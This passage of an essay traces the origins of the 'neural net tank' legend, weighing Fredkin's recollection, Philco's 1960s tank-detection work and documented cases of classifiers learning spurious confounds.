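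Some versions of the story confuse overfitting with a confound that runs through the whole collection. In Andrew Ilachinski's book on cellular automata (2001), the network does no better than chance on pictures outside its training set because it had learned the time of day. If those pictures came from the same collection, the time of day would still have worked as a cue. A network that fails on held-back pictures from its own collection has usually overfitted to individual training pictures. In a 2017 discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* on the website Hacker News, several programmers treated the story as a warning against overfitting. Branwen replied that held-out data are very good at detecting overfitting but "do nothing about dataset bias", his term for such a confound.

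### Fredkin's question

On February 26, 2013, Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on how a "random net" could be trained to detect tanks in a picture. When the speaker finished, Fredkin stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with the tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely trained itself to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

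Fredkin's is the only account by someone who says he was there when the story started, and in it nobody discovers what the network had learned. He did not say that the speaker agreed with him or that anyone checked. He described only two pictures. One may have looked brighter on the screen only because somebody had printed that slide lighter, and one pair is little evidence about any other photographs the speaker may have used.

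Fredkin was writing some fifty years after the event, when versions with sunny and cloudy days had been circulating for more than twenty years, and his memory of the weather may come from them. The conference talk, the "random net" and the objection from the audience are less likely to, since none of the popular versions includes them. Someone who wanted to confirm the legend would also probably not have reduced it to a question.

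The remark could easily have spread, since Fredkin and Minsky were colleagues at MIT and Dreyfus taught there for most of the 1960s. It may be linked to the 1992 version, but nobody has documented a connection.

### Was the speaker from Philco?

Branwen thinks Fredkin heard Laveen Kanal or Neal Randall's group from Philco describe their tank detector between about 1960 and 1963. The speakers couldn't have known on the spot whether his objection was right. Someone in the audience liked the objection and repeated it, and after a few retellings people were describing the possible flaw as an actual one. Philco might have corrected the rumor by publishing more about the detector, but the army classified the final reports and the funding went elsewhere. As the story spread, people invented missing details, such as how the researchers discovered the flaw. Dreyfus then printed one version, which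 most later writers followed closely.

The place and date fit better than Branwen's account suggests. Kanal and Randall's group gave its talk on target detection in August 1964 at the WESCON convention, which alternated between San Francisco and Los Angeles and was in Los Angeles that year. The talk took place 48 and a half years before Fredkin's email, close to his "half a century". Fredkin had a professional reason to attend such a talk, though there is no record that he did. His company, Information International, worked on digitizing images and had military customers.

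If this was the talk, Fredkin's question did not prompt Philco to reduce its pictures to black and white, a possibility Branwen raised. Philco's paper describing that step, which made overall brightness harder to use, appeared in the same month as the convention, and its engineers had already discussed the Laplacian in 1962. They would have had a partial answer for Fredkin, though it did not cover changes in contrast.

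The subject fits as well. Philco's is the only group known to have worked on armored tanks in aerial photographs by 1964.

Fredkin's "random net" does not match the machine Kanal and Randall described. In the early 1960s, the term was a natural description of a perceptron like the Mark I, which had random wiring. Kanal and Randall called their method a "two-level statistical classification procedure", and their machine had regular wiring and calculated weights. Someone who had followed the talk would not have said that it "trained itself". After fifty years, though, Fredkin might have called any learning machine by the name of the best-known kind.

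The pair of pictures is harder to reconcile with Philco's work. Philco designed its detector from many small samples of tanks and of other images, and no surviving account mentions photographs of one field with and without tanks. A speaker might have shown such a pair only to introduce the problem. But Branwen looked at the photographs in the 1964 paper and thought the lighting was similar throughout, whereas Fredkin remembered a difference so plain that he could point it out from his seat. If both men are right, either a Philco speaker showed pictures that are not in the paper, or the speaker was from somewhere else.

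Branwen also noted that the number of images in Philco's paper matches the number in the story. Among the versions he collected, however, the 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without first appear in Fraser's, in 1998. If the match is not a coincidence, the figures must have passed by word of mouth for 34 years without getting into any of the earlier written versions. It seems more likely that someone made up a round number.

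The classification of Philco's reports could explain why the company never answered the rumor, if there was one, but it would not have stopped its engineers from replying in general terms. They defended their approach in print in 1968. Kanal's 1991 foreword, published a year before the Dreyfus article, doesn't mention the weather. Perhaps he had never heard the story or didn't think it was about him. The classified reports may also have influenced the story itself. Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky was said to have told a version in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier in which the results were classified. But secrecy is an obvious detail to add to any story about the army.

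### Other candidates

Branwen thought the story was unlikely to have come from another army project, because he would expect other projects to have left reports, and tanks do not seem to have been a major subject of early neural network research. The record is fuller than he assumed, with many companies working on automatic target recognition by 1965. Most of them left little trace, so Philco may stand out partly because its papers survived.

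Cornell's perceptron is the best match for a "random net", but Murray trained it on silhouettes, which show no weather, and none of his targets was an armored vehicle. The CIA's 1963 file describes another learning machine, CONFLEX I. Its known tests on tanks belong to the program that ended in 1966, which is rather late for the date Fredkin gave, and the engineers used photographs of several kinds of target rather than of a single field. SRI planned a small machine with perceptron logic for the army, but the tanks in its aerial photographs were oil storage tanks. Fredkin could conceivably have misremembered a talk about these, although it is hard to see how anyone could have photographed the same field with and without them.

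The full program survives for one large meeting in the right city and period. The *Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference* (1961) cover three days in Los Angeles that May and, according to the foreword, include every technical presentation. Minsky spoke there about problem solving. J. R. Singer described a recognizer with photocells arranged in rings and spokes, so that a letter produced the same code at any size. Philco engineers contributed a paper, but it was about a program for doing algebra. "Analysis of Perceptrons", by H. D. Block of Cornell, is the paper most likely to have discussed a "random net". None of the titles mentions tanks or aerial photographs.

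Block or another speaker could still have shown a pair of pictures as an illustration. This was also only one of many meetings. WESCON came to Los Angeles in 1960 and 1962 too, and Branwen guessed that Fredkin might have been at Caltech or the RAND Corporation, where an informal seminar might not have left a program. Philco's 1964 talk is still the best candidate because its title and location fit, but the match depends on one old memory that differs from Philco's work on two important points.

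### The case that something like it happened

Some people doubt that the story is only a legend. In the comments on *Detecting Tanks*, one reader guessed that "the basic thing did happen", though not quite as people usually describe it. Someone else thought calling it true was a stretch. In the Hacker News discussion, a programmer argued that professionals had repeated the story for so long because it was "totally believable".

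Minsky is the most important witness on this side. In the same video he told a second story, from his own experience, about a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from chorales by conservatory students. Looking through the scores, Minsky noticed that in one corner of the page one group had single whole notes and the other usually had four quarter notes. The perceptron could have separated the two groups by that corner alone, and his friend checked and confirmed that it had.

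Minsky gives no such details about the tanks. As Branwen points out, he doesn't identify the researchers, the institution or the date, and he doesn't claim to have seen the pictures. He may have known more than he said, or he may have been repeating what Fredkin told him, with the film in place of the weather. His account of the chorales is still good evidence that a perceptron could learn a confound and that researchers could overlook it.

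Later examples are well attested. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, described one from his own work on recognizing insects. His project had specimens from 54 classes, sorted into boxes by class. Student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol varied from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well. The researchers then mapped the parts of each picture that it relied on and found that these were the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich's lesson was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the specimens in random order, the bubbles would not have differed systematically between classes. The army's photographer could have applied the same lesson by photographing the wood with and without tanks on each of several days.

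In a 2017 contest to identify fish, Gidi Shperber found that a network solved the problem almost immediately on the first photographs, then failed on the contest's separate validation set. The boat where a photograph was taken predicted the type of fish. The case closely resembles the tank story, in which a third set of pictures also revealed a confound that the first test had missed.

Some supposed parallels are weaker. One participant in the Hacker News discussion cited a network meant to identify individual whales that relied on the waves instead. Another answered that this network had never performed much better than guessing, so no one had believed it worked. Branwen lists a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had trained this bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice, but a writer in 2017 presented it as an accident.

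Such a complete failure may also be unusual. Branwen cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained a classifier to recognize cars in one large collection of photographs and then tested it on another. Its score fell from 57 to 36 percent, a serious but partial loss. A photograph contains many clues, and a classifier usually learns some that relate to the object itself. To fall from a perfect score to chance, as in the tank story, it must rely almost entirely on the confound. That is more likely when there are only two classes, few photographs and one obvious difference between the classes, as was normal in the 1960s.

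Branwen argues that modern networks are much less likely to learn overall brightness, because programmers often standardize the brightness of pictures first and many networks have already learned to recognize a thousand kinds of object before they are trained on tanks. Critics on Hacker News disputed the first reason, saying that most popular networks subtract one average calculated over the whole collection, so a dark photograph remains darker than a bright one. Whoever is right about modern networks, a 1962 perceptron that received raw brightness readings had neither protection.

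These cases make it likely that somebody's tank detector at some time learned something irrelevant. The army's 1997 review found that the early target recognizers did much worse in conditions outside their training set. One version of the story that Branwen collected, from a Reddit user in 2015, sounds like a memory of such tests. In it, the army tries missile seekers on tanks in northern Germany with excellent results, but the seekers fail elsewhere because they had been responding to the trees. Some of the versions set in the 1980s may owe more to such experiences than to anything Fredkin said in Los Angeles. But none of this is evidence for the story's particular events, including the two days of weather and the successful held-out test.

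### What the silence can show

Kaufman gave three reasons for thinking the story was made up. The earliest versions already called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he assumed that the events would have been only five to ten years old. The story makes listeners feel cleverer than the experts. And many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to set the record straight.

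He withdrew part of the first reason in 2017, after a reader pointed him to Philco's paper and he realized how early this research had begun. If the events were thirty years old by 1992, it is not surprising that people were vague about them. The second reason explains why the story would spread whether or not it was true. The third is the strongest, but it has also weakened somewhat. An engineer who was 35 in 1962 would have been about 67 when Pereira asked about the story on RISKS and about 88 when Kaufman looked into it, and the army might have forbidden him to discuss the project. Fredkin did come forward, and he remembered a question.

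The absence of a record counts more heavily against the story if the events were likely to leave one. Suppose someone initially gives a version of the story a 50 percent chance of being true. If such events would have left a findable record nine times out of ten, the absence of one should lower that probability to about 9 percent. If they would have left one only one time in ten, it should fall only to about 47 percent.

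The most dramatic versions are therefore the least believable. If the Pentagon had accepted a system, ordered new photographs and sent the system back, there would have been contracts and test reports, and dozens of people would have known. The same goes for a failed demonstration in front of officers, and even more for robot tanks firing at nothing in the Gulf War. Some of this paperwork might still be classified, but even the far less memorable tests of CONFLEX on tanks came to light in the CIA's files. In Minsky's version, a few researchers just had the film developed again and carried on. That would have left almost no record, so the lack of one is hardly evidence against it.

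Branwen also takes Fredkin's failure to mention any confirmation of his suspicion as evidence that there was none. Branwen reasons that the field was small then, so Fredkin would probably have heard of a confirmation and mentioned it. That is reasonable, but Fredkin might never have heard of one if the sponsor had classified the results. The speaker could also have compared the brightness of the two groups of photographs and found no difference, without Fredkin ever learning of it, and this would have left as little trace as a confirmation.
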